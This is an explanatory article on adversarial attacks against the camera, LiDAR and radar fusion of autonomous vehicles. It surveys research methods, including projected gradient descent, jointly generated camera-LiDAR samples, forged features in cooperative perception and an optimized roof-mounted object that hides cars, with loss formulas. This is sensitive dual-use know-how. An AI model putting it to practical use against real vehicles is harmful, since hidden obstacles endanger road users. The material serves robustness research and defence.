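# Multi-source adversarial attacks on the perception of autonomous vehicles

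## How a driving system combines its sensors, and what an adversarial sample is

An autonomous vehicle uses measurements from its sensors to steer and brake. Most designs carry several kinds of sensor, such as cameras, LiDAR and radar. LiDAR scans the surroundings with laser pulses and times the reflections, while radar uses reflected radio waves. Neural networks turn the measurements into a list of nearby objects. Engineers combine the sensors partly for accuracy and partly for safety, because one sensor may catch what another misses. Makers differ in how much they combine sensors. Chi, Msahli and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*, contrasted Tesla's Autopilot, whose core sensors are cameras, with Waymo, which adds LiDAR.

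The networks have a well-known vulnerability to adversarial samples, which are inputs that someone has changed on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. The change is often too small for a person to notice. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, observed in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that until recently most research on adversarial samples dealt with one kind of data at a time. A source is one stream of sensor data, such as the camera images or the radar returns. A multi-source adversarial sample is a matched set of changed inputs to two or more sources, built to mislead the system that combines them. The attacker may edit stored data, or may introduce an object or a false signal into the physical world that changes what several sensors record.

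### From an obstacle to the brakes

A car travelling at 25 miles per hour needs 7 metres to brake, according to *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021). If there is a traffic cone in its lane, the driving system has to add the cone to its list of objects before the car is within 7 metres of it. The car travels about another metre for every tenth of a second of delay.

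The camera records colour and texture, so the orange plastic shows up well in daylight. A network draws boxes around objects in the image and gives each box a label and a confidence score. However, the image does not directly record distance, and it is much less useful at night or when the camera faces a low sun.

LiDAR measures distance. It outputs a point cloud, a set of 3D points, in which the cone appears as a small cluster rising from the road. The cloud contains no colour information, and rain, snow and fog degrade it. Because a LiDAR can produce millions of points per second, many systems divide the space into cells and keep only a summary of each cell, such as the number of points and their average height. They often flatten the cells into a bird's-eye view (BEV), a top-down map of the scene.

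Radar measures range, direction and, from the Doppler shift of the returning wave, speed. It reaches about 200 metres and works in rain and fog, but its resolution is coarse. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists as one benefit that the speed reading separates moving objects from static clutter. This is little help in detecting a stationary object such as a traffic cone.

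The sensors' blind spots overlap more than their usual description as complementary suggests. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2025) rates both camera and LiDAR as poor in fog, and only radar as high. Even without an attack, fog can leave the system with one good source out of three.

After detection, the planning stage predicts how the objects will move and chooses a path, and the control stage issues the steering, acceleration and braking commands. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a systematic review of attacks on vehicle perception, points out that each stage relies on the output of the one before it. If a perception error leaves the cone off the list of objects, the planner may well choose a path straight through it, and the brakes never receive a command, even though planning and control are working as designed.

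### Where the sources meet

Somewhere between the sensors and the list of objects the system has to combine its data, and designs differ in where. Wei and colleagues describe the options with three functions: an encoder $E$ that turns data into features (the internal numbers from which a network computes its output), a decoder $H$ that turns features into detections, and a fusion step $G$. For camera data $D_1$ and LiDAR data $D_2$ the main designs apply these functions in different orders:

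- Early fusion, which combines raw data: $Z = H(E(G(D_1, D_2)))$
- Feature-level fusion, which combines features inside the network: $Z = H(G(E(D_1), E(D_2)))$
- Late fusion, which combines finished detections: $Z = G(H(E(D_1)), H(E(D_2)))$

CRF-Net (2019), a camera-radar detector, uses early fusion. It projects the radar points into the camera image and learns how far to stretch each point vertically. BEVFusion (2023) fuses features from different sensors by placing them in one bird's-eye view. CLOCs (2020) uses late fusion, pairing camera boxes with LiDAR boxes where their geometry and object class agree.

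A cascaded model instead uses one sensor's data to choose where to search the other's. In Frustum PointNet (2018), a camera network draws a box around an object in the flat image, the system extends that box into a 3D wedge, and a second network looks for the object among the LiDAR points inside the wedge. Wei and colleagues classify this as early fusion, but the order of the steps matters more to an attacker than the label. If the camera network misses the cone, the system doesn't search the LiDAR points for it, even if they outline it clearly.

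Late fusion needs a test for whether two boxes belong to the same object. The usual test is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover (or volume, in 3D). If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset sideways by 50 pixels, they overlap in 5,000 pixels and together cover 15,000, so their IoU is one third. A late-fusion system projects the LiDAR box into the image and matches it with a camera box if their IoU exceeds a set threshold. Researchers also use IoU to score a detector's box against the true box, so an attack can count as successful when the detector still reports the object but puts it in the wrong place.

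Both open-source driving systems that Cao and colleagues examined in 2021, Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI, used late fusion, with hard-coded rules for matching and priority. Such rules are easier to debug than a network, and engineers can swap the camera or LiDAR model without changing the rest of the system. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes bird's-eye view (BEV) as the main approach to feature-level fusion but says no single fusion level is best everywhere. The survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) says late fusion tolerates missing data but can produce inconsistent decisions. Attack results for one of these designs therefore may not hold for another.

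### What an adversarial sample is

Training a network means lowering a number called the loss, which measures how far the output lies from the right answer. The training procedure holds the data fixed and adjusts the network's parameters. An attacker does the reverse: the parameters stay fixed, and the input changes so that the loss goes up. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's problem as

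$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

where $x$ is the original input, $y$ the right answer, $\theta$ the parameters, $\delta$ the change and $S$ the set of changes that the attacker may make. A common choice of $S$ is that no pixel may move by more than some small $\varepsilon$. Much depends on this limit. Without it the attacker could paint the whole image black, and nobody would learn anything about the network from its failure to find a cone. The formula describes an untargeted attack, in which any wrong answer will do; in a targeted attack the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance and lowers the loss towards it.

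The simplest way to tackle the problem takes a single step. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker raises the loss, and the attacker moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

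Here $\alpha$ is the size of a step, and the projection $\Pi$ puts any pixel that has left the permitted range back at its edge. With a limit of 8 brightness levels and steps of 2, a pixel that keeps moving up reaches its limit after four steps; the fifth would take it to 10, and the projection returns it to 8. (The name says "descent" because the method descends on the negative of the loss.)

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points on two standard sets of small images, and found that the runs ended at different samples with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other method using only gradients would do much better. In 2025, NIST still listed PGD among the notable attacks, but it also described many defences that seemed robust against weak attacks and later failed against stronger ones. A failed PGD run is therefore some evidence of robustness, but not proof.

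All this assumes that the attacker can edit the numbers. On a road nobody can, and an attack has to be physically realizable, which means that some object or signal in the world must produce the change. It also has to survive different distances, viewing angles and light. The standard remedy is to optimize an average over such variations,

$$\max_{\delta \in S} \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[L(\theta, t(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

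where each $t$ is one random transformation, such as a rotation or a shift. Researchers call this expectation over transformation.

How much the attacker knows about the model makes a large difference. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model fully and can compute its gradients exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows nothing about the model's internals but may be able to feed it inputs and observe the outputs. NIST defends white-box tests as a measure of the worst case, though Chi and colleagues note that the networks in most commercial driving systems are black boxes to outsiders, which makes white-box results seem of little practical relevance. Transfer connects the two settings, because a sample built with full knowledge of one model often works against another. An attacker can train or download a substitute model, attack it, and try the resulting sample on the real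 target.

A universal attack is a single perturbation or object that works across many scenes. This is important in driving because the attacker rarely knows exactly which frame the car's camera will record.

Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the intended error occurs, but each study defines the trial and the error for itself. Cao and colleagues used a strict standard, counting a success only if the camera model and the LiDAR model both missed the object. The rate also depends on which scenes are counted. Suppose a detector misses an ordinary cone in 10 of 100 scenes and an altered cone in 70, including those same 10. The success rate is 70 percent of all scenes, but about 67 percent (60 of 90) of the scenes in which the detector found the ordinary cone. The gap can be wider for a detector that often misses ordinary objects.

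### A toy detector with two sources

A hypothetical detector adds a camera score and a LiDAR score and reports an object if the sum exceeds a threshold. For the cone in the lane, the sum exceeds the threshold by 0.9, an amount called the margin. Each score is a weighted sum of input numbers. The camera supplies 30 numbers with a weight of 0.2 each, and LiDAR supplies 10 with a weight of 0.4 each. The attacker may change each of these numbers by at most 0.1.

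The most harmful change to the camera data moves all 30 numbers in the bad direction and removes 30 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.6. The most harmful change to the LiDAR data removes 10 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4.

| Changed source | Distance from the threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.9 | object reported |
| camera only | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | object reported |
| LiDAR only | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | object reported |
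| camera and LiDAR | 0.9 − 0.6 − 0.4 = −0.1 | object missed |

In a linear detector the gradient is the same everywhere, so these are the exact worst cases within the limit. Testing the sensors one at a time would correctly show that the detector withstands every permitted change to either one alone. It can still fail when both change, because the two changes reduce the same margin. With the camera data at their limit, anything above 0.3 of the available 0.4 through LiDAR is enough for the attack to succeed.

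Real detectors are not linear, and the damage done through two sources can be more or less than the sum of the parts. The toy also takes its weights as given, whereas in practice they come out of training. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, studied that step with a linear model of their own. Each of their two sources carries some information that only it has, plus a part that both share. If the true weight of the shared part is 1, a model can take it half from each source, or 0.1 from one and 0.9 from the other, and make no errors on clean data either way. An error of one unit in the shared part then shifts the output by 0.1 if it enters through the first source and by 0.9 through the second. Accuracy on clean data cannot tell these models apart. (A plain least-squares fit does happen to split the weight evenly, so the lopsided case is a possibility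 and not a necessity.)

Seven years later, the lopsided case looks common, at least for cameras and radar. Zhou and colleagues tested five camera-radar models on recorded driving data, applying eight kinds of change to the images and three to the radar points. Moderate image changes severely degraded object detection and depth estimation, while the radar changes did much less harm, particularly to detection. They attribute this to the models' heavy dependence on dense camera features and to the filtering that sparse radar data usually go through. The image changes were blurs and lens distortions that were not optimized against the models, so the results show how much these systems depend on the camera but do not give a worst case. Because the study changed only one source at a time, it also does not show what happens when both change together.

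### The assumption under test

The argument for using several sensors as a protection against attack is that at least one source will generally give the correct result, so there is always some possible fusion method that relies on the source nobody has attacked. Cao and colleagues stated this argument in 2021 to challenge it. Kim and Ghosh had described a similar intuition in 2019, that each source has its own sensing device and a physical attack need not corrupt them all at once.

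The assumption has two parts, which can fail separately. At least one source has to be right, and the system in the car has to follow that source. The second part is a stronger condition than requiring only that some possible system would follow it.

The toy detector shows how much the second part matters. Suppose it uses late fusion instead of a common sum, with a separate threshold for each source, and the cone clears each threshold by 0.5. The camera change of 0.6 now makes the camera miss the cone, but the LiDAR change of 0.4 is too small to make LiDAR miss it. Whether the same attacker can remove the cone then depends on the reporting rule. If the system reports an object when either source finds it, the cone stays on the list even under both changes, but if both sources must find it, the camera change alone removes it.

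An attacker may also want the car to brake for something that is not there, and the "either" rule is weak against this because a false detection in a single source is enough. Any rule for settling disagreements has a weakness of this kind. Khan and colleagues note that the fusion logic itself becomes another component on which safety depends and which attackers can target. The evidence from other fields is mixed. NIST cites work in which models with several kinds of input resisted attacks somewhat better, and other work in which attacks on all inputs at once succeeded.

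### Four ways to build a multi-source sample

Published attacks construct their samples in four ways, which differ in what the attacker optimizes and in whether the samples have cross-sensor consistency, meaning that the data from all sources could have come from one physical scene. A system that compares data from its sensors may detect samples that lack this consistency.

*Separate perturbations* are the most direct extension of older work. The attacker computes one perturbation for the camera network and another for the LiDAR network, then applies both. This procedure does not ensure that the altered image and the altered point cloud agree. It is also awkward to carry out in the physical world. Cao and colleagues considered combining stickers for the camera with laser signals for LiDAR, but objected that this costs more, is easier to notice and needs precise synchronization.

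*Jointly generated perturbations* come from a single optimization over both inputs at once,

$$\max_{\delta_c \in S_c,\ \delta_l \in S_l} L\left(f(x_c + \delta_c,\ x_l + \delta_l),\ y\right)$$

where $f$ is the whole fused system and the subscripts stand for camera and LiDAR. The optimization can spend its effort where the fused system is weakest, as in the toy detector, where 0.6 through one source and a little over 0.3 through the other will do. Consistency still does not come for free. The attacker has to add it, for instance as a penalty on image and point-cloud pairs that no real scene could produce.

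With *one physical object* the unknown is no longer a change to data. It is the object itself, its shape or its surface, and both inputs follow from it:

$$\max_{O \in S} L\left(f(R_c(O),\ R_l(O)),\ y\right)$$

Here $R_c$ and $R_l$ simulate how the camera and the LiDAR would record the object $O$. Their outputs are automatically consistent because both sensors measure the same object. However, this gives the attacker less freedom, since a change of shape, such as a dent that spoils the point cloud, also alters the image, whether or not that helps the attack. A sticker changes the object's colour but leaves the point cloud nearly unchanged.

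*Coordinated signals* interfere with the sensors' measurements without changing the scene. The attacker sends false light or radio signals to two or more sensors so that all of them register the same thing, typically an obstacle that does not exist. Khan and colleagues simulated one such combination, infrared light for the camera and false LiDAR returns, using only digital data. To keep the sources consistent, the attacker must aim and time the signals so that the false object appears in the same place, at the same moment and with a plausible size in every source, even as the car moves.

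## Generating false camera and LiDAR data together: the two attack models of 2021

Separate perturbations and jointly generated ones appear side by side in an early journal paper on the subject. Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Source Adversarial Sample Attack on Autonomous Vehicles*, built one attack of each kind. Their parallel attack model takes the original image and the original LiDAR data and generates an adversarial sample from each separately. Their fusion attack model generates both samples at once from a single low-dimensional vector, a short list of numbers that captures how the two sources correlate. (The word "fusion" in the name refers to how the attacker builds the samples. It does not refer to the fusion step in the car.)

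According to Xiong and colleagues, experiments on real data showed both models to be more powerful and more efficient than the best existing attacks. The paper's abstract gives no figures and does not name the target networks, the datasets or the competing attacks. It also does not describe the networks inside the two models or report which model performed better. That comparison would be the more interesting result, since only the fusion model uses the correlation. However, attack generators in general share a design that explains why one might expect both models to be fast and the fusion model to coordinate its false camera and LiDAR data.

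### Training a network to produce the attack

Projected gradient descent has to compute a new change for every frame. If a run takes 40 steps and each step needs 10 milliseconds to pass through the detector and back, altering one frame takes 0.4 seconds, during which a camera recording 20 frames per second delivers eight more. A generator is a neural network that takes a frame and outputs a change to it. The attacker trains it in advance on many recorded scenes, after which it needs only one pass per frame and no further access to the model under attack.

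The training usually lowers a sum of three terms. For a generator $G$, one source and an attacked model $f$, a typical form is

$$\min_G\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[L_{\text{attack}}\big(f(x+G(x))\big) + \alpha\, L_{\text{real}}\big(x+G(x)\big) + \beta \max\big(0,\ \|G(x)\| - c\big)\right]$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the second and third terms count. The attack loss is low when the model makes the error that the attacker wants, for instance when its confidence in a car falls towards zero. The realism loss comes from a second network, the discriminator, which trains alongside the generator to tell altered frames from real ones. The generator lowers this loss by producing frames that the discriminator classifies as real. The last term is a size penalty, which stays at zero until the change exceeds a budget $c$ and then grows with the excess.

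A generator and a discriminator trained in this way form a generative adversarial network (GAN). "Adversarial" refers to the contest between the two networks, not to attacks, although here the generator is used in one.

The realism loss and the size penalty discourage different kinds of changes. The realism loss penalizes changes like a faint regular grid over the whole image, which is small but which no camera would produce. The size penalty discourages large changes that can look natural, such as painting out a car and filling in the road behind it. Both terms also work against the attack loss, and if the attacker sets $\beta$ too high, the generator learns to make changes too small to affect the detector.

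In this general scheme, a parallel model consists of two generators, one for images and one for point clouds, trained separately with their own losses. The point-cloud generator needs its own version of the size penalty because its values are positions in space. The attacker also has to decide whether this generator may add and delete points or only move them.

For a fusion model the natural design is one encoder with two decoders. The encoder compresses an image and the matching point cloud into a vector $z$. One decoder, $D_c$, turns the vector back into an image, and the other, $D_l$, turns it back into a point cloud. An image may contain a million numbers and the vector only a hundred, so the vector has no room for every pixel and every point. Training on real pairs favours facts that help to reconstruct both, such as the presence of a car 20 metres ahead and slightly to the right. The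 attacker then shifts the vector by some amount $\eta$ and decodes the result:

$$x_c' = D_c(z+\eta), \qquad x_l' = D_l(z+\eta)$$

The same $\eta$ enters both decoders. For a small shift, the image changes by roughly $J_c\,\eta$ and the point cloud by roughly $J_l\,\eta$, where the matrices $J_c$ and $J_l$ record how strongly each output number responds to each number in the vector. If one of the hundred numbers encodes the car's distance, changing it makes the car larger or smaller in the image and moves its points closer or farther in the cloud.

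The shared vector cannot make the strongest possible attack any stronger, because an attacker who changes the image and the point cloud freely, within the same limits, could reach every pair the vector can produce. An attacker who adjusts a hundred numbers instead of a million gives up nearly all of that freedom. The vector may still help in practice, because a search over a hundred numbers is much easier and a single change can damage both sources in the same scene, which two unconnected generators do only by chance.

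### Why the successes should fall in the same scene

How much that luck matters is easy to work out. Suppose a late-fusion system reports an obstacle when either source detects it, so an attacker who wants to hide a car has to fool both. The attack on the camera works in 70 of 100 scenes and the attack on LiDAR in 60. If the successes are independent, both occur together in 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 of the scenes. If they line up as well as possible, the camera fails in every scene where LiDAR fails, and the joint rate rises to 0.6, although neither attack has improved. They can also line up badly:

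| How the successes fall, in 100 scenes | Both fooled | Camera only | LiDAR only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| independently | 42 | 28 | 18 | 12 |
| aligned as far as possible | 60 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| opposed as far as possible | 30 | 40 | 30 | 0 |

For success rates $p_c$ and $p_l$ and a correlation $\rho$ between the two successes, the joint rate is

$$P(\text{both}) = p_c\,p_l + \rho\sqrt{p_c(1-p_c)\,p_l(1-p_l)}$$

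With the rates above, the square root is about 0.22, so a moderate correlation of 0.4 raises the joint rate from 0.42 to about 0.51. A coupled attack can be weaker on each sensor and still hide the car more often. If it fools the camera in half the scenes and LiDAR in the same half, it hides the car 50 times out of 100, compared with 42 for two stronger but unrelated attacks.

If the system instead reports the car only when both sources detect it, the attacker fails only in the scenes in the last column. Independent successes then hide the car in 88 scenes and aligned successes in only 70, so the correlation hurts the attacker under this rule.

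The figure of 0.42 is probably also too low an estimate of the joint success rate for real attacks with these single rates. A distant or half-hidden car covers few pixels and returns few LiDAR points, so attacks on either source will tend to succeed there, and both will tend to fail on a large car close by. Even two unconnected generators would therefore succeed together more often than the product of their single rates. To show that the shared vector helps, an experiment would have to compare the fusion model's joint success rate with the parallel model's measured joint rate on the same scenes, rather than with that product.

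A feature-level system has no separate detections to count. Coupling could still help, because changes to both sources reduce a single margin, as in the toy detector, and must do so in the same frame.

### From a changed image to a changed point cloud

A second attack of 2021 links camera and LiDAR data differently. In *Multi-view Correlation based Black-box Adversarial Attack for 3D Object Detection*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2021) attacked detectors that fuse the two sources. They used a black-box setting because they considered it closer to practice.

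Their method has two steps. A generator first produces an adversarial image. In place of the target's gradients, the design relies on an auxiliary network for semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel as car, road, building and so on. The second step uses the correlation between camera and LiDAR to map the adversarial image into the space of the point cloud, which yields the matching LiDAR sample. This asks a lot of transfer. A sample built with a segmentation network has to work against a detector, and a change that began in the image has to remain harmful after its translation into 3D points. (Liu and colleagues cite an earlier method for generating adversarial samples with a GAN, which Chaowei Xiao and colleagues published in 2018.)

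Camera geometry only partly determines how to translate a change in the image into a change in the LiDAR data. A point $X$ metres to the side and $Z$ metres ahead appears $FX/Z$ pixels from the centre of the image, where $F$ is the focal length in pixels. With $F = 700$, a point 2 metres to the right and 20 metres ahead appears 70 pixels right of centre, as does a point 4 metres to the right and 40 metres ahead. The attacker can use this geometry to find which LiDAR points belong to a changed pixel, but not to work out how far a point should move when its pixel becomes slightly darker.

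One option is to estimate the rate from recorded pairs. Liu and colleagues cite Harold Hotelling's 1936 paper on canonical correlation, a method that finds weighted sums of two sets of measurements that vary together as closely as possible. That suggests a statistical link as well as a geometric one. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR perception, describes the correlation as one in a latent subspace, a compressed representation related to the vector in the fusion model. The survey classes the attack as digital and describes its aim as removing objects.

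The two designs still differ in how they link the image and LiDAR data. The fusion model generates both samples from one vector, so the search can in principle exploit a LiDAR weakness that has no counterpart in the image. In the chain from image to point cloud, the LiDAR change depends on the image generator's output, so a badly chosen image change also makes the LiDAR change worse, but the attacker doesn't need the target detector's gradients.

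Liu and colleagues reported that the method was effective on KITTI, a public collection of recorded driving scenes that many detection studies use, but their abstract gives no rates. *Navigating Threats* notes that KITTI's scoring counts a detected car as correct only if its 3D box overlaps the true box with an IoU above 0.7. Suppose an attack shifts the detected box of a 4-metre-long car forward by 0.75 metres and changes nothing else. The IoU is then 3.25 / 4.75, or about 0.68, so the car counts as missed even though the detector still reports it less than a metre from its true position.

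The two 2021 papers contributed generators that produce matched false data for two sources. Xiong and colleagues wrote that the leading attacks dealt with one source at a time. Liu and colleagues claimed more, writing that nobody had studied attacks on fusion models, but *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020) had already examined attacks on several detectors that take a camera image and a point cloud, and it cited earlier work on weaknesses across more than one input. It found that fusion models withstood attacks on a single source better than single-source models did. Early fusion was typically more robust than what the study called late fusion, at least before adversarial training (training on adversarial samples). That "late" design joined features inside the network, so it is more commonly called feature-level fusion.

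*Probing Vulnerabilities of Vision-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, a 2025 workshop study of newer detectors, attacked the camera and LiDAR inputs of several bird's-eye-view models. It concluded that multiple inputs greatly improve detection but also open new channels for attack and so increase vulnerability. This conclusion and the more reassuring finding of 2020 can both be true, because a second source helps while its data is clean but gives attackers another way to do damage once they can change it too.

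*CMS-Attack*, a later attack on LiDAR-camera detectors, searches over structured changes to the LiDAR data. Its tests include a black-box setting in which the attacker sees only the detector's final decisions. The paper's literature review finds that most earlier attacks on fusion use only one form of perturbation, such as an image patch or a set of false points.

### Who could change both streams at once

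To use generated data in an attack on a vehicle's own sensors, an attacker must replace both the camera and LiDAR data between the sensors and the perception networks before the system processes the frame. The attacker could do this through malicious software on the driving computer, altered sensor firmware, or a mechanic's access to the internal network. Any of these would be a serious security breach even without adversarial data.

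Adversarial samples may be an odd choice for an attacker with that much access. Someone who controls the driving computer could delete a car from the finished list of objects or command the brakes directly, without having to fool a network. Samples make more sense if the attacker controls only the sensor side and cannot reach the planner. Small changes also leave recordings that look ordinary, so an investigator who replayed the data after a crash would see a normal street and no obvious reason why the detector missed a car.

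Those circumstances are fairly special, so the digital attack is easier to justify as a test than as a realistic threat. It measures how little the two inputs have to change before a detector fails, which is useful to know even if no real attacker ever uses this method.

A generated pair may also be one that no real scene could produce. Real LiDAR data follow physical rules. Each point lies in the direction of a laser pulse, so ordinary measurement error can move it nearer or farther but not sideways into a gap between pulses. A solid object leaves a shadow behind it, a region with no points. Decoders trained on real pairs tend to reproduce these regularities, but training does not guarantee it, so a pair can be well correlated statistically and still lack cross-sensor consistency.

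The size of the changes affects whether a consistency check can detect the attack. If the changes to both sensors' data stay below ordinary sensor noise, the image and LiDAR data remain a believable recording of the original scene, including the car, and comparing the raw data would reveal nothing wrong. If the generator deletes the car's LiDAR points but barely changes the image, the camera shows a car where LiDAR shows open road, and a consistency check could detect the mismatch.

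Even if the first pair passed such a check, it would not be physically realizable, because no object on the road can change the brightness of each pixel by a separately chosen amount. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021) raised this objection to existing attacks on fused sensors and used a solid object instead.

### False data from another car

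Xiong and colleagues also simulated attacks in vehicular ad hoc networks, in which cars exchange messages directly by radio. These networks make access easier for an attacker. If a car accepts sensor data from other cars, the attacker can send it false data without breaking into it.

Research on this scenario now centres on cooperative perception, in which connected cars combine their sensor data to see past obstacles and beyond their own range. *From Threat to Trust* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2025) explains why the cars seldom exchange raw data. One LiDAR frame takes up about 4 megabytes, and the whole driving system may have only 100 milliseconds to respond. Sending a frame within that time would take 320 megabits per second for each sender, on a radio channel that may be only 20 megahertz wide. The leading systems therefore send features extracted from the data, which the receiving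 car fuses with its own. A malicious sender can forge these features directly and avoid much of the work of producing a matched image and point cloud, because nobody looks at a feature map and it does not have to resemble a photograph.

The harm an attacker can do depends on its position in the network. An outsider who jams the radio can at worst leave the victim with only its own sensors, which cover less of the scene but still provide genuine data. An insider, who has valid credentials or controls a compromised car, can send false features that hide an object from the victim. As Wang and colleagues describe them, earlier insider attacks needed changes so large that a simple check for out-of-range values could catch them. These attacks also relied on the attacker receiving every message the victim received, which is unrealistic when some cars are out of the attacker's radio range.

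SOMBRA, an attack by Wang and colleagues, avoids both problems by targeting the attention mechanism, the part of the fusion network that sets the weight of each car's features. It optimizes the false features so that they also raise the attacker's own weight. In a hypothetical case with five equally weighted cars, a false feature would enter the result at one fifth of its size. If the attacker's weight rose to 0.9, the same feature would count 4.5 times as much. In tests of four cooperative perception algorithms on OPV2V, a set of simulated driving scenes, SOMBRA removed objects with a 99 percent success rate, whether the targets were particular objects or many at once. It needed about 1 percent of the perturbation of earlier methods and no knowledge of honest cars other than the victim.

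Wang and colleagues also proposed a defence, LUCIA, which checks the features from different cars for consistency and gives less weight to those it scores as less trustworthy. It succeeded against about 95 percent of targeted attacks and more than 90 percent of adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. These results are strong, but they come from simulated scenes. A consistency score requires something to compare, which may be missing where cooperation is most useful. If a pedestrian stands behind a parked lorry and only one other car can see her, the receiving car has no second view to check that car's report against, whether it honestly reports the pedestrian or falsely reports an empty pavement. Attackers can also target the trust between cars, as *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026) describes.

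## A textured object on a car roof that hides the car

A solid object avoids the consistency problem of generated camera and LiDAR data. Tu and colleagues designed such an object in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021). They inserted a computer model of it on the roofs of vehicles in recorded driving scenes, then adjusted its shape and colours until a detector that fuses camera and LiDAR data missed many of these host vehicles. A car behind a host vehicle could fail to detect it and drive into it. The roof suits the attack because other traffic rarely blocks the view of it.

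Tu and colleagues attacked MMF (multi-task multi-sensor fusion), a feature-level fusion detector with an image branch and a LiDAR branch. It projects the image features into 3D, combines them with the LiDAR features and outputs boxes in a bird's-eye view. They had full access to the detector, so their main experiments were white-box.

### Rendering one object for two sensors

The object is a mesh, a closed surface of small triangles. The attacker can move the corners of the triangles, called vertices, and recolour the faces. To test a candidate object on the detector, the attacker needs an image and a point cloud that include it, so Tu and colleagues simulated both sensors. For each vehicle, they fitted a car shape to the recorded LiDAR points, treated the top 20 centimetres as the roof, and put the object at its centre, facing the same way as the vehicle. The whole process is automatic,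 which is essential with tens of thousands of vehicles.

For LiDAR they used ray casting. The simulation sends out rays at the angles of the real sensor's pulses and computes where each ray first meets a triangle. For a ray that starts at $o$ and runs in direction $d$, and a triangle with normal $n$ (the direction perpendicular to its surface) and a vertex at $a$, the distance to the hit is

$$t = \frac{n \cdot (a - o)}{n \cdot d}$$

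and the new LiDAR point lies at $o + t\,d$. If the triangle faces the sensor squarely, pushing it 2 centimetres towards the sensor brings the point 2 centimetres nearer. If it is tilted by 60 degrees, the same push along its normal moves the point 4 centimetres. Either way the point slides along its ray and never leaves it, so the simulated data keep the geometry of a real scan.

Gradients are harder to compute for images because an ordinary renderer assigns each pixel entirely to whichever triangle lies in front. Moving an edge very slightly usually changes no pixel, so the gradient carries no information about which way to move it. Tu and colleagues used a differentiable renderer that blends the triangles near each pixel, with weights that fall off gradually with distance. A triangle might have a weight of 0.27 when its edge is one pixel away and 0.38 when it is half a pixel away, so even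 a small movement has a measurable effect. Triangles on the far side of the object also receive some weight, which lets the gradient reach parts of the surface hidden from the camera. The renderer models the sun as a single distant light source.

The simulation also has to get occlusion right, since a lorry may stand in front of the object and the object hides whatever is behind it. In the point cloud, where an original point and an added one lie along the same line of sight, the simulation keeps the nearer. Pixels have no recorded distance, so Tu and colleagues projected the LiDAR points into the image and used a separate network to fill in distances for the pixels in between. They then drew the object only where it was nearer than the recorded scene.

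With both simulations in place, the chain rule carries the detector's loss $L$ back to the object. For vertices $V$, colours $T$, image $x_c$ and point cloud $x_l$,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial V} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_c}\frac{\partial x_c}{\partial V} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_l}\frac{\partial x_l}{\partial V}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial T} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_c}\frac{\partial x_c}{\partial T}$$

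Suppose moving one vertex outwards by a centimetre lowers the loss by 0.03 through the point cloud but raises it by 0.01 through the image. The loss falls by 0.02 overall, so the optimization moves the vertex outwards. Colours affect the loss only through the image, because the simulated LiDAR measures only positions.

### What the optimization lowers

A detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes for one car, and the car stays on the list of objects if any of them survives. The missed-detection loss therefore adds up all boxes $b$ that overlap the host's true box $b^*$ and have a confidence score $s_b$ above 0.1:

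$$L_{\text{miss}} = \sum_b -\,\text{IoU}(b, b^*)\,\log(1 - s_b)$$

A box with an IoU of 0.8 and a score of 0.9 contributes −0.8 × log(0.1), or about 1.84. If the score falls to 0.2, the contribution is −0.8 × log(0.8), or about 0.18. The slope with respect to the score is IoU/(1 − s), which is 8 at a score of 0.9 and 1 at 0.2. The optimization therefore acts mostly on confident, well-placed boxes, which would otherwise keep the car on the list.

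The false-detection loss has the opposite purpose. It covers the boxes that overlap no real object at all:

$$L_{\text{false}} = \sum_b \log(1 - s_b)$$

Raising the score of such a box from 0.2 to 0.9 lowers its term from about −0.22 to −2.30. The attacker minimizes the sum, which favors objects that make the detector report vehicles where there are none.

Left to itself, the optimization might produce a ball of spikes. A smoothness term discourages that by comparing each vertex $v_i$ with the average position of its neighbours $N(i)$:

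$$L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_i \left\| v_i - \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} v_j \right\|^2$$

The penalty for a vertex that sticks out by 3 centimetres is nine times the penalty for one that sticks out by 1 centimetre. Tu and colleagues also capped the object's size, at 0.8 metres in each horizontal coordinate and 0.5 metres in height. Read literally, their formula applies these limits in both directions from the centre, which would allow an object 1.6 metres across and a metre tall, the size of a bulky piece of luggage. The attack grew stronger as they relaxed the limits.

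The full objective averages over the whole dataset of scenes $x$ and true boxes $y$:

$$M^* = \arg\min_M\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[L_{\text{miss}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{false}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{smooth}}\right]$$

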